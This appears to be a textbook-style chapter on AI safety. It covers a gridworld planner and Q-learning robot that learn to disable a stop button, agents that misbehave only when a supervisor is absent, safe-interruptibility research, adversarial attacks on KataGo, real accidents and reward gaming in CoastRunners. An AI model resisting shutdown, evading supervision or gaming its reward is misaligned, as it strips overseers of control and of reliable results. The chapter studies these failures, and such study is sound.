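The robot again has to get from (1,2) to (4,2), round the walls at (3,2) and (3,3), but a person with a stop button is now watching. On each step, the person has a 0.1 chance of pressing the button, which ends the trip. Entering (1,3), in the top left corner, disables the button for all later steps, but the person can still press it during the step into (1,3).

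The A* program described earlier counts each step as 1 and records only the robot's position. It returns a five-step route along the bottom row that avoids (1,3), since any route through that corner takes at least seven steps. The robot completes all five steps with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The program doesn't include this probability, so it would return the same route even if the person pressed the button on every second trip.

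Now a programmer makes two changes. The first is to the state, which records whether the button is live as well as where the robot is. This turns ten states into twenty at most. The second is to the cost. Instead of counting steps, the program is to find the route with the best chance of arrival. That chance is a product, 0.9 for every step taken while the button is live, whereas A* adds costs up. Logarithms convert the one into the other:

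−ln(0.9^k) = k × (−ln 0.9) ≈ 0.105 k

Here k is the number of steps with a live button. Each of these steps costs about 0.105 and every other step costs nothing, so the route with the lowest total cost is also the one most likely to reach the goal. The old heuristic, the distance to the goal, would overestimate these small costs, so h has to be 0.

From the start, the robot can move to (1,1), (2,2) or (1,3), each of which costs 0.105. After (1,1) or (2,2), any further step raises the total to 0.211, because the button is still active. After (1,3), further steps add nothing. The program always selects the state with the lowest cost so far, so it follows the steps from (1,3) to (4,2) before it explores any state that costs 0.211. Ties go to the lower row, as before, so the robot moves up to (1,3), comes straight back down to its starting cell and then heads for the goal.

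| Route | Steps | Steps with a live button | Cost | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | 5 | 0.527 | 0.59 |
| Through (1,3) | 7 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.90 |

So the robot goes out of its way to disable its stop button. Disabling the button is an instrumental goal in Omohundro's sense, because the programmer asked only for the best chance of arrival. The program learned nothing from experience and did not modify itself. It isn't particularly capable either, since A* dates from 1968 and the whole problem fits on a sheet of paper. The search procedure stayed the same, and only the content of the model and the objective changed.

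Both changes were necessary:

| | Cost of 1 per step | Cost of being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| State records position only | Direct route | Direct route |
| State records position and button | Direct route | Route through (1,3) |

In the top right case, the program adds 0.105 to a route's cost for every step because it can't represent a disabled button, so the shortest route is also the safest one it can find. In the bottom left case, the program has an accurate model of what (1,3) does, but a live button adds nothing to a route's cost, so the detour only makes the route two steps longer.

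Broersen's objection describes the top row. A program that has no state for the button can't plan to disable it, however long it searches. Boudry's conditional goal corresponds to the bottom-left cell. There the robot is in effect told to "take the fewest steps, for as long as nobody stops you", and an interrupted trip doesn't count as a bad one, so it leaves the button alone even though it knows about it.

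A time limit alone would not have the same effect. The robot's goal in the bottom right case ends after a single trip of seven steps, and the robot still disables the button. Having the person use the button rarely would not help much either. As long as only the chance of arrival counts, five risky steps are worse than one, whether the risk on each step is one in ten or one in a million. Penalising time does help, because if every step also carries a penalty of more than 0.21, the two extra steps outweigh the reduction in risk and the robot takes the direct route. But this penalty is high. It means that the designer would accept a 19 per cent cut in the robot's chance of arriving to save one step.

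We can test Boudry's non-resistance clause in the same way. If entering (1,3) carries a penalty of 10, the robot takes the direct route again. Now suppose that passing through (2,3) jams the door to the room where the person sits, so nobody can reach the button for the rest of the trip. A programmer who knows this will include the door in the model. If the penalty still applies only to (1,3), A* will take a seven-step route through (2,3), with a path cost of 0.211 and a 0.81 chance of arrival. The clause worked as written but did not cover this second way of avoiding the button. To cover both, the programmer would have to penalise any action that leaves the person unable to stop the robot, and include enough information in the state to recognise such actions.

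The example leaves out the most contested part of Omohundro's argument, which is how a system comes to know about its off switch. Here a person wrote the button into the problem, along with the chance of its use and the effect of entering (1,3). A* could not have derived any of this from a map of ten cells. The example also treats the person at the button as a fixed probability, whereas a real person might see the robot heading for the corner and press the button immediately.

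A programmer could still write such a problem without meaning to. Suppose the engineers of a hospital delivery robot want it to avoid corridors where trips tend to fail, so they use its records to give each corridor a penalty based on the number of unfinished trips. If the records list a nurse pressing the stop button in the same way as a flat battery, the planner will tend to route the robot through corridors where nurses are less likely to stop it.

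## Harm that narrow programs cause

A program can be unsafe because it works against the people who run it, as the robot on the grid did when it went out of its way to disable its stop button. It can also be unsafe because someone gets hurt when people use it. A program that doesn't represent its operators can't plan against them, but it can still injure a child or bring down an aircraft.

In several of the accidents below, the program responsible was a reflex controller rather than a planner. A reflex controller chooses an action by applying fixed rules to its latest readings.

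### Hands, mountains and a missing bridge

Omohundro's dangerous chess robot was imaginary, but a real one injured its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Open in July 2022. The robot arm removed a piece from the board, and the boy quickly put another on the same square. In the video that The Washington Times (2022) describes, the arm then moved to grab the new piece and closed on his finger instead. Adults took about 15 seconds to free him. His finger was broken, and he finished the tournament in a cast, according to the BBC's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open*.

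A chess robot searches for a move, then moves an arm to carry it out. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the search went wrong. Ryan Calo, a professor at the University of Washington who had read various reports of the accident, thinks the robot was reaching for a chess piece and got the boy's hand. In Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?*, he argues that the robot's programmers should have made it able to tell a thumb from a pawn. If he is right, the arm worked as a simple reflex agent that closed its gripper on whatever stood on a given square.

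Angelova and McCluskey (2022) report in *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* that the president of the Moscow Chess Federation suggested the operators had overlooked some flaws. He also said that a player has to give the robot time after making a move, and that the robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident. That record is weak evidence of safety, because the earlier players may simply have kept their hands away.

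Route planners can look ahead only by using the data in their map. *Google Maps said a hike would take 5 hours* (Steacy, 2026) reports that hikers who had planned their trip with Google Maps had to be rescued from an extremely difficult trail in British Columbia. According to Crowe's *You Probably Shouldn’t Use Google Maps for Hiking* (2026), the app had shown 5 hours and 13 minutes for a hike that takes 8 to 14 hours, and Google bases its estimates on walking in cities. The app's walking times were therefore too low by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.7. Such an error may not change which route is the shortest, since the app may underestimate every mountain path by the same factor, but it matters because people use the total time to decide whether to set out.

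A fact missing from a program's map can do more harm than a wrong number. Philip Paxson drowned in September 2022 when his car went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. According to the Associated Press (Schoenbaum, 2023), his family's lawsuit alleges that he was following Google Maps and that Google knew about the collapse. The court filing includes emails from another resident, who had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature to report the bridge two years before the death. Google confirmed that it had received her report, but the family claims that it did nothing. The company said it was reviewing the lawsuit. If the family's account is correct, the planner failed in the same way as the grid planner with bricks on its route, because its map was out of date.

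### Aircraft that acted on bad data

The Boeing 737 MAX tended to pitch up, so Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS to counter this. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, appeared too steep. This is another reflex rule. It works well enough when the reading is accurate, but Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor.

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing all 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that in both cases a faulty sensor caused MCAS to force the plane into repeated nose dives until the pilots could no longer recover.

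Boeing had relied on the pilots to catch such a malfunction. Business Jet Traveler reports the congressional finding that this assumption was wrong and that the pilots were largely unaware of the system. According to Courthouse News, Boeing's simulator data showed that pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose the problem and respond, while federal guidelines assumed 4 seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

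On the two flights, the pilots were trying to raise the nose while MCAS pushed it down because one number was too high. One could describe this as a program working against its operators, but MCAS didn't predict what the pilots would do or choose an action because it would defeat them.

In a more recent case, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus flying from Cancun to Newark, suddenly lost altitude on 30 October 2025, and several people were hurt (Michigan Public, 2025). Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The European regulator, EASA, traces the weakness to a software update in the ELAC, an onboard computer that helps turn commands into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. The ELAC is therefore also a controller, not a planner. EASA's early statement, quoted in AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft*,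 called the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

### Knight Capital loses count

Trading software can do great damage without moving anything physical. The best account of one such case is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight, a large stockbroker, consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

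Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to stock exchanges. SMARS received a customer's order, the "parent", and split it as needed into smaller "child" orders. An old SMARS function, Power Peg, had counted the shares already traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the share counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

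In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading began on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it.

In the textbook's terms, the counter was an internal state that made Power Peg a model-based reflex agent, able to tell a finished order from an unfinished one. Without the counter, the function kept repeating the same action, like the vacuum cleaner stuck against its wall. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order. Knight lost over $460 million. The trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than ten per cent, which affected other investors.

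Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Another part of the order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass this on to SMARS. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started there as well.

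### When everyone takes the fastest route

Route planners can also cause harm even when each one works perfectly. The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so the trip is almost instant when the road is empty and takes 1 hour when everyone uses it.

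A driver who wants the fastest trip will choose the narrow road, since it never takes longer than the wide one and is faster whenever anybody else stays off it. Every driver can reason this way, so they all take the narrow road, x is 1, and the trip takes everyone 1 hour.

Now suppose somebody could assign drivers to roads. The average time over all drivers is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75. Half the drivers take the narrow road and arrive in 30 minutes, and the other half take the wide road and arrive in an hour, as they did when everyone took the narrow road. But this won't last if drivers are free to choose, because anyone on the wide road could save nearly half an hour by switching. A driver who switches slows down everyone already on the narrow road, but that delay isn't part of the driver's own travel time.

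If only half the drivers know about the narrow road, traffic happens to split in the best way, and the average trip takes 45 minutes. If the others then install a navigation app, each app returns a fastest route for its user, and they move to the narrow road too. The average rises to an hour. The drivers who already used the narrow road lose half an hour each, and the newcomers gain nothing.

The example shows what can happen, but not how often it does. On a real road network, an app may just as well help drivers avoid a jam. Mathematicians have also shown that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, letting drivers choose their own routes makes the average trip at most a third longer than the best possible average. Pigou's example reaches that limit, so it is the worst case of its kind.

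Errors in a shared map can divert a lot of traffic. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three Perthshire villages could no longer get out. A similar error affected Germany's A3 motorway during a morning rush hour in March 2026. *Tisuće vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške*, in Večernji list, reports that queues formed at the exits and on nearby local roads, although police confirmed that the motorway had been open all along.

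The opposite error occurred in Pittsburgh, where Apple Maps and the state transport department's website sent drivers onto a street that was closed for bridge works. A resident there counted about 40 cars every 15 minutes between the closure signs, according to WPXI's *Some GPS programs guiding drivers to closed Commercial Street* (2026).

One car on a single-track road is a minor nuisance, and the trouble in Scotland came when enough planners shared one false map entry to block a village. These are incident reports, and all three incidents began with a wrong map, so they don't measure how often correct directions make traffic worse, which is what Pigou's example is about. That example leaves out the people who live beside the narrow road. A planner that scores routes only by its user's travel time gives no weight to their peace and quiet.

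### Causes and ordinary remedies

Most of these accidents had more than one cause, and each cause has a familiar engineering remedy:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | A chess robot that can't tell a hand from a piece; a map with a bridge that has collapsed | Add what is missing, and correct the map when users report errors |
| Wrong objective | A planner that counts only its user's minutes | Add a cost for what the objective leaves out, such as traffic on village roads |
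| Bad input | A faulty sensor; a false report that a road is closed | Compare independent sources, and choose a safe response when they disagree |
| Misplaced trust | Boeing's assumption that pilots would react in time; hikers who relied on a city walking speed | Test with real users, warn them and train them |
| Many users at once | Every driver on the narrow road | Spread users over several routes, or charge for the crowded one |

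The remedies can be modest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to receive data from two sensors before the 737 MAX could fly again, according to KSL's *US House report*. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault, though not always which sensor is wrong. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation at Knight could have caught the missed server. It also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. On Pigou's roads, a toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time would be enough. At x = 1/2, the travel time plus the time value of the toll equals the hour that the wide road takes, so no driver gains by switching.

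People can inspect a wrong objective in these programs fairly easily because somebody wrote it down. When a system learns its objective, people may not know what it has learned.

Misuse is missing from the table because it needs no fault in the program. The same route planner can guide an ambulance to a patient or a burglar to an empty house, and the proof that A* finds an optimal route applies to both. A chess engine will analyse a position for a student after a game or for a cheat during one, because its input doesn't include who is asking or why. Better search makes the program more useful to both. The remedies therefore have to act on people and on access to the program. For example, a tournament can ban phones from the playing hall, and a company can restrict who may enter destinations for its delivery robots.

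### Why the remedies work

A fault in one of these programs stays in place while an engineer looks for it. A route planner with an outdated map keeps returning the same blocked route until somebody corrects the map. The planner does not represent the engineer or the fact that it is being tested, so given the same inputs it behaves the same way in a test as in use. Similarly, MCAS could not look for a way to go back to one sensor after the FAA had required two.

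Some faults are harder to reproduce because their trigger is rare. Airbus can't cause a burst of solar radiation, but the weakness remained in the affected computers while engineers worked on it. On 28 November 2025, about a month after the JetBlue incident, the FAA ordered operators to modify or replace the software before the aircraft flew again. Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that soon afterwards, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work.

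A fault also keeps causing harm until people repair it or stop using the program. The 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash, and the same weakness brought down a second aircraft. Repairing one fault doesn't reveal others. Ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened. The company changed the system involved but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

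Engineers need to check a planner again after each repair, because a search that loses its best option turns to the next best. If a map company adds a penalty to one village road, cars may start to appear in the next village. Engineers can run the planner again, find the second road and penalise that too. The planner has no reason to prevent the next repair, because its model contains roads and travel times but not the people who edit the map. The stop-button robot was different because its model included a way for people to intervene.

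## What changes when an agent learns

The planner on the grid disabled its stop button only because a programmer had included the button in the problem description. A robot that learns from reward can learn to take the same detour even if nobody has described the button to it.

### Learning a route by trial and error

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines a reinforcement learning problem by its states, its actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a starting state. A search problem has most of the same parts. A* takes the rule for next states as input and uses it to work out a whole route. Many learners never receive that rule, so they try an action and observe the state and reward that follow.

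Rewards can arrive many steps apart, so the learner needs a way to compare early ones with late ones. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Training aims at a policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 for the fifth action counts as 0.9^4, or about 0.66.

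Q-learning is one of the standard methods. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every action a in every state s. The entry estimates the discounted reward to come if the robot takes a in s and chooses the best-looking action at every step after that. Each time the robot acts, the program updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves from its old value towards the new estimate.

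A Q-learning robot starts on the grid with a learning rate of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering the goal at (4,2). Every entry in its table starts at 0, so all moves have equal value and the robot wanders at random. If it picks the four directions equally often and stays put when it hits a wall, it takes about 98 moves on average to first reach the goal. It must arrive from (4,1), because the goal's only other neighbour can be reached only through the goal. The entry for moving up from (4,1) then becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and all other entries remain 0.

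Suppose the robot then happens to follow the five-step route on every trip. On the second trip, it moves right from (3,1) to a cell whose best entry is 0.5, so the entry for that move becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. One move later, the entry for (4,1) rises to 0.75.

| After trip | (1,2) right | (2,2) down | (2,1) right | (3,1) right | (4,1) up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
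| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| Eventually | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Information about the goal spreads back one cell per trip and doesn't reach the start until the fifth trip. A* found the same route after examining six cells, before the robot moved.

The learner's method is slow, but it can discover changes without being given a new map. If builders knock down the wall at (3,2), A* needs a corrected map, but a learner that still makes occasional random moves will eventually step through the gap, collect its reward sooner and raise the entries for the short route.

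### How a learner finds the stop button

A learning agent can come to use anything in its surroundings that affects its reward and that its actions can influence, whereas a planner uses only what its designers wrote down.

An agent can learn to respond to things that affect its rewards, including the people supervising it. In one of the environments that Leike and colleagues built, the shortest path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present on half the trips, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The designers wanted the agent to take the long way round every time. Both learning algorithms they tested learned to take the short path whenever the supervisor was away. Like a route planner, these agents had no built-in model of a supervisor, but the supervisor's presence changed their rewards.

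The stop button works as before. On each step, a person has a 0.1 chance of pressing it, which ends the trip with no reward. Entering (1,3) disables the button for the rest of the trip. A lamp shows whether the button is live, and the robot's camera detects the lamp, so the table has separate entries for each cell with the lamp on and off. The programmers reward arrival and never mention the button.

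While exploring early on, the robot sometimes enters (1,3), which turns the lamp off. No trip ends early after that, so the lamp-off entries rise to the values they would have without interruptions. The lamp-on entries also average in the trips that ended without a reward. If the learning rate shrinks slowly enough for the averages to settle, moving right from the start is worth 0.9^4 for the delay times 0.9^5 for the chance of arriving, or 0.387. Moving up towards the button is worth 0.9^6 for the longer delay times 0.9 for the chance of arriving, or 0.478, so the robot learns to make the detour.

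If the discount were below 0.81, the two extra steps would reduce the robot's discounted reward more than the button does, and the robot would go straight to the goal.

Some learners wouldn't need the lamp to find a detour. Suppose a program knows only the robot's position, tries complete routes and keeps the one on which the robot arrives most often. One seven-step route goes up to (1,3), across to (2,3), down the second column and along the bottom row. The robot arrives on 90 per cent of trips by this route, against 59 per cent by the direct route, so the program settles on it. The planner that recorded only position could never find this detour, but the learner finds it without representing the button. An engineer who inspected the program would find nothing to show that the route is connected with being stopped.

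### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for learners that neither avoid nor seek interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot learns that going out often brings no reward, so it has more reason to stay inside. The reward function is correct, but the human interruptions distort what the robot learns.

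Their remedy begins by having the interruption temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action, rather than having the world stop the robot. They call a learner safely interruptible if, however often it is interrupted, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Q-learning meets this definition. Its update uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the robot gets to take it. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that the robot actually takes next:

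Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s′,a′)]

If a′ is a forced stop, its low value leaks into the entry for the action before it. The grid shows how much this matters. Let a press replace the robot's move with "stop", which ends the trip and is worth 0, and let the random exploration die away:

| Learner and record | Right (direct) | Up (towards the button) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, recording the press as a result of the robot's own move | 0.387 | 0.478 | Detour |
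| Q-learning, recording the forced "stop" as the action taken | 0.656 | 0.531 | Direct |
| Sarsa, recording the forced "stop" as the action taken | 0.430 | 0.531 | Detour |

In the middle row, a press lowers only the entry for "stop". The entry for moving right changes only when the robot actually moves right, so the direct route keeps the value it would have if the person had gone home. Orseau and Armstrong also fix the leak in Sarsa by having the program update with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

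The proofs in "Safely Interruptible Agents" assume that the world has finitely many states, that each state can be reached from every other, and that the robot keeps trying every action in every state. The chance that pressing the button stops the robot may approach certainty over time but can't start there, because a robot that somebody always stops at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. The paper also extends a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run. This responds to the worry, which the paper attributes to Omohundro among others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The paper leaves open whether policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, can easily be given the same property. This gap is important because developers often train language models with methods of this family.

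Leike and colleagues tested the theory a year later. Their agent has to pass through a corridor with a tile that holds it until the trip ends half the time. A button elsewhere disables the tile. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and every step costs 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, lists the direct route as 8 steps and 42 points if nothing interrupts it, and the route over the button as 12 steps and 38 points. An interrupted trip runs to the limit of 100 steps and scores −100, so the direct route averages −29 and the reward heavily favours using the button.

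A2C, an algorithm that adjusts its policy from its own experience, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning that uses a neural network, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicts, but the researchers first had to change their code so that when the interruption turned "left" into "up", Rainbow recorded "up". The first two rows of the table above differ in the same way. So a safely interruptible algorithm isn't enough if the program records the wrong action.

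The experiment was small, with one grid, two algorithms and 20 training runs for each algorithm. The researchers dropped the worst quarter of those runs. But the results agree with the proofs, and A2C's behaviour shows that a learner can discover an off switch from reward alone.

In another of their environments, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points, but an agent that drinks it moves mostly at random afterwards and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank it because Q-learning values each state as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, and so does not account for the random moves that follow. Q-learning does not account for the person at the button for the same reason. When Sarsa's update replaced Q-learning's, Rainbow learned to leave the flask alone.

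Researchers still use the off-switch test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes it in a set of environments for agents built on language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* also translates its grids into office tasks such as a database migration. Its agents receive the layout and the effects of each action but no information about safety, so they have to discover the dangers by experience.

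### What AlphaZero and MuZero learn

Learning doesn't always bring an off switch within a program's reach. It depends on which part of the program training produces.

Stockfish learns only its evaluation function. A better network changes which chess positions the engine prefers, and nothing else.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns more. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and it taught itself to play by playing against itself. Its neural network has two outputs for any position: a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. Both feed into a Monte Carlo tree search. The estimate takes the place of playing the game out at random, and the probabilities steer the search towards promising moves. At each stored position, the program selects the move with the highest value of

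v + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where v is the average estimate over the n simulations of that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, and N and c have the same meaning as in the simpler rule. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training therefore adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the results of finished games. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

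AlphaZero is a counterexample to the claim that learning by itself makes a goal-directed program dangerous. It started from random play and became stronger than the best programs of its day, but its actions are still only legal moves, and its reward depends only on how games end. Cutting the power during training doesn't produce a finished game that counts as a loss, so the network has nothing to learn from it.

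A careless engineer could let events outside the game affect what the program learns. Suppose the training software scored every game interrupted by a power cut as a loss for both sides. Longer games would be more likely to be interrupted, so training would tend to favour short ones. The program would then have learned to avoid interruptions slightly, but only through legal moves, and it would still have no control over the power supply.

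MuZero, a later DeepMind program, also learns its model. Its search relies on a network rather than the game's rules. For each imagined move, the network predicts the reward, the likely next moves and the eventual result. DeepMind trained it on Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games.

| Program | People supply | Training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Rules, search, objective | Evaluation |
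| AlphaZero | Rules, search, objective | Evaluation and move probabilities |
| MuZero | Search, objective | Model, evaluation and move probabilities |
| Q-learning robot | Actions, reward | The value of each action, with no model |
| Robot trained on nurses' ratings | Actions, a way to collect ratings | The objective, and perhaps more |

Broersen doubts that a very wide search space could be manageable. This doubt is weaker when an agent learns its model, because the model can include things that no designer thought to list, as long as they appear in the input and help to predict reward. MuZero's input was a board or a game screen, so no operator appeared in it. A hospital robot of the same design would have cameras, which would show nurses pressing stop buttons.

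Learning the objective creates a different risk, because the agent may then pursue a goal that nobody chose, even if its model and search are perfect.

### KataGo's blind spot

A* is proven to return a shortest route on its map. Q-learning has a weaker guarantee. Its entries converge on the right values if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A Go program can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Its network estimates the values of the rest from those it has visited, and no theorem limits how wrong its estimate for a particular position may be.

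*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a search for such mistakes in KataGo, a free Go program that plays better than any human and, like AlphaZero, learned largely by playing itself. The researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary found that it could let KataGo build a group of stones that closes into a ring, then surround the ring and capture it. This strategy doesn't depend on playing Go well. It works because KataGo rates the group as safe until the group can no longer be saved.

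The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo used almost no search. More search barely helped KataGo, as the adversary still won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (tree-search simulations) per move.

KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to its training. Against the retrained network, the original adversary's wins fell to 118 in 2,000 games with almost no search, and to none in 400 games at 600 visits. But after the researchers trained their adversary further, it beat the retrained network too, in one game at 100,000 visits. An earlier trick, which exploited how KataGo passed its turn, had been easier to fix by hand.

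*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later defences, including more of this training and a different kind of network. None withstood a newly trained adversary. One such adversary, which aims for larger, oblong rings, won 56 per cent of its games against a 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits. The original attack won more often against an undefended network, so the training seems to have made the weakness harder to exploit. More search also lowers the adversaries' win rates, but neither it nor the training has removed the weakness.

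Shannon warned that his hand-made chess formula probably had counterexamples, but anyone could read its few weights and start looking for them. Nobody can read KataGo's network that way, and its results against strong players didn't reveal the flaw that a program trained to find weaknesses exposed. This flaw makes KataGo less reliable, but it affects only games of Go. Such flaws matter more in a learning agent whose actions have effects outside a game, because its operators can infer little from a long record of good results about how it will behave in situations the record doesn't include.

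### Wiener and Samuel

Long before AlphaZero, people argued about game-playing programs that learn. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about them in Science in May 1960. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program was Wiener's main example, replied in the same journal that September.

Samuel had begun the program at IBM in the early 1950s. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, it played various opponents, including itself, learned from its wins and losses, and began beating Samuel quite early on. In Wiener's account, such a program scores positions with a weighted formula much like Shannon's, but from time to time it stops playing and works out which weights would have fitted its wins better than its losses.

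Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Draughts programs that learned clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training, and he concluded that people no longer had completely effective control over them. He also worried that a machine may act so fast that people understand what is wrong only after the damage is done. For example, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output might go bankrupt over unsold bottles before realising the mistake. A machine that learned to launch missiles would have to train on war games, because a real war would leave nobody to learn from it. If the game's rules for victory differed from what a country wanted, the machine might win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener wrote that people should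 therefore make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

In his reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the odd malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

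Samuel was right that a draughts program that beats its author has not escaped his control in any worrying sense, since he can still switch it off and rewrite it. Wiener did not distinguish outplaying the author from escaping the author's control, and AlphaZero has since shown that a program can do the first without the second. Wiener's evidence, Samuel's program, was also weaker than it sounded. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, from the University of Alberta, calls the program a milestone but adds that it never performed as well as claimed.

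Samuel's general principle has fared worse. Nobody put the blind spot into KataGo or instructed A2C to press the button. The principle still holds in the sense that people wrote the training procedure, but then it is no reason to feel safe, because that procedure also produced the harmful behaviour. Samuel concedes even more by allowing for subsidiary intentions. Staying switched on in order to arrive is such an intention, and the planner on the grid derived it from its programmer's rules without any will or magic.

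Wiener's point about speed has held up, although it doesn't depend on learning. Knight Capital's old code, which did not learn, did its damage within an hour. Wiener's warning about purposes applies to planners too, but it is harder to follow with a learning agent. An engineer can read the reward in advance but finds out only through training what else in the environment affects the reward.

Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1981), commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on an earlier paper by Wiener, called the later Wiener almost paranoid about automation and judged his fears largely unjustified. That was a fair verdict on two decades of computers that mostly ran hand-written programs, but it is weak evidence about strong learners. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, partly because he thought computers would always be severely limited, and had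 mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones.

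## How a learning agent comes to pursue the wrong goal

An agent can learn to pursue something its designers never intended, even if they checked the reward before training. One cause is specification gaming, in which the reward is wrong and the agent scores well on it in a way the designers didn't foresee. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something that only coincided with it during training. The agent then keeps pursuing that thing competently in new situations where the two no longer coincide.

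Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple test for whether an agent's bad behaviour comes from a wrong reward, which is to score that behaviour with the training reward. The reward was wrong if the score is high, but if the score is low, the reward was right and the agent learned something else.

### When the reward is wrong

The best-known case of specification gaming involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI trained an agent to play it, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three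 targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

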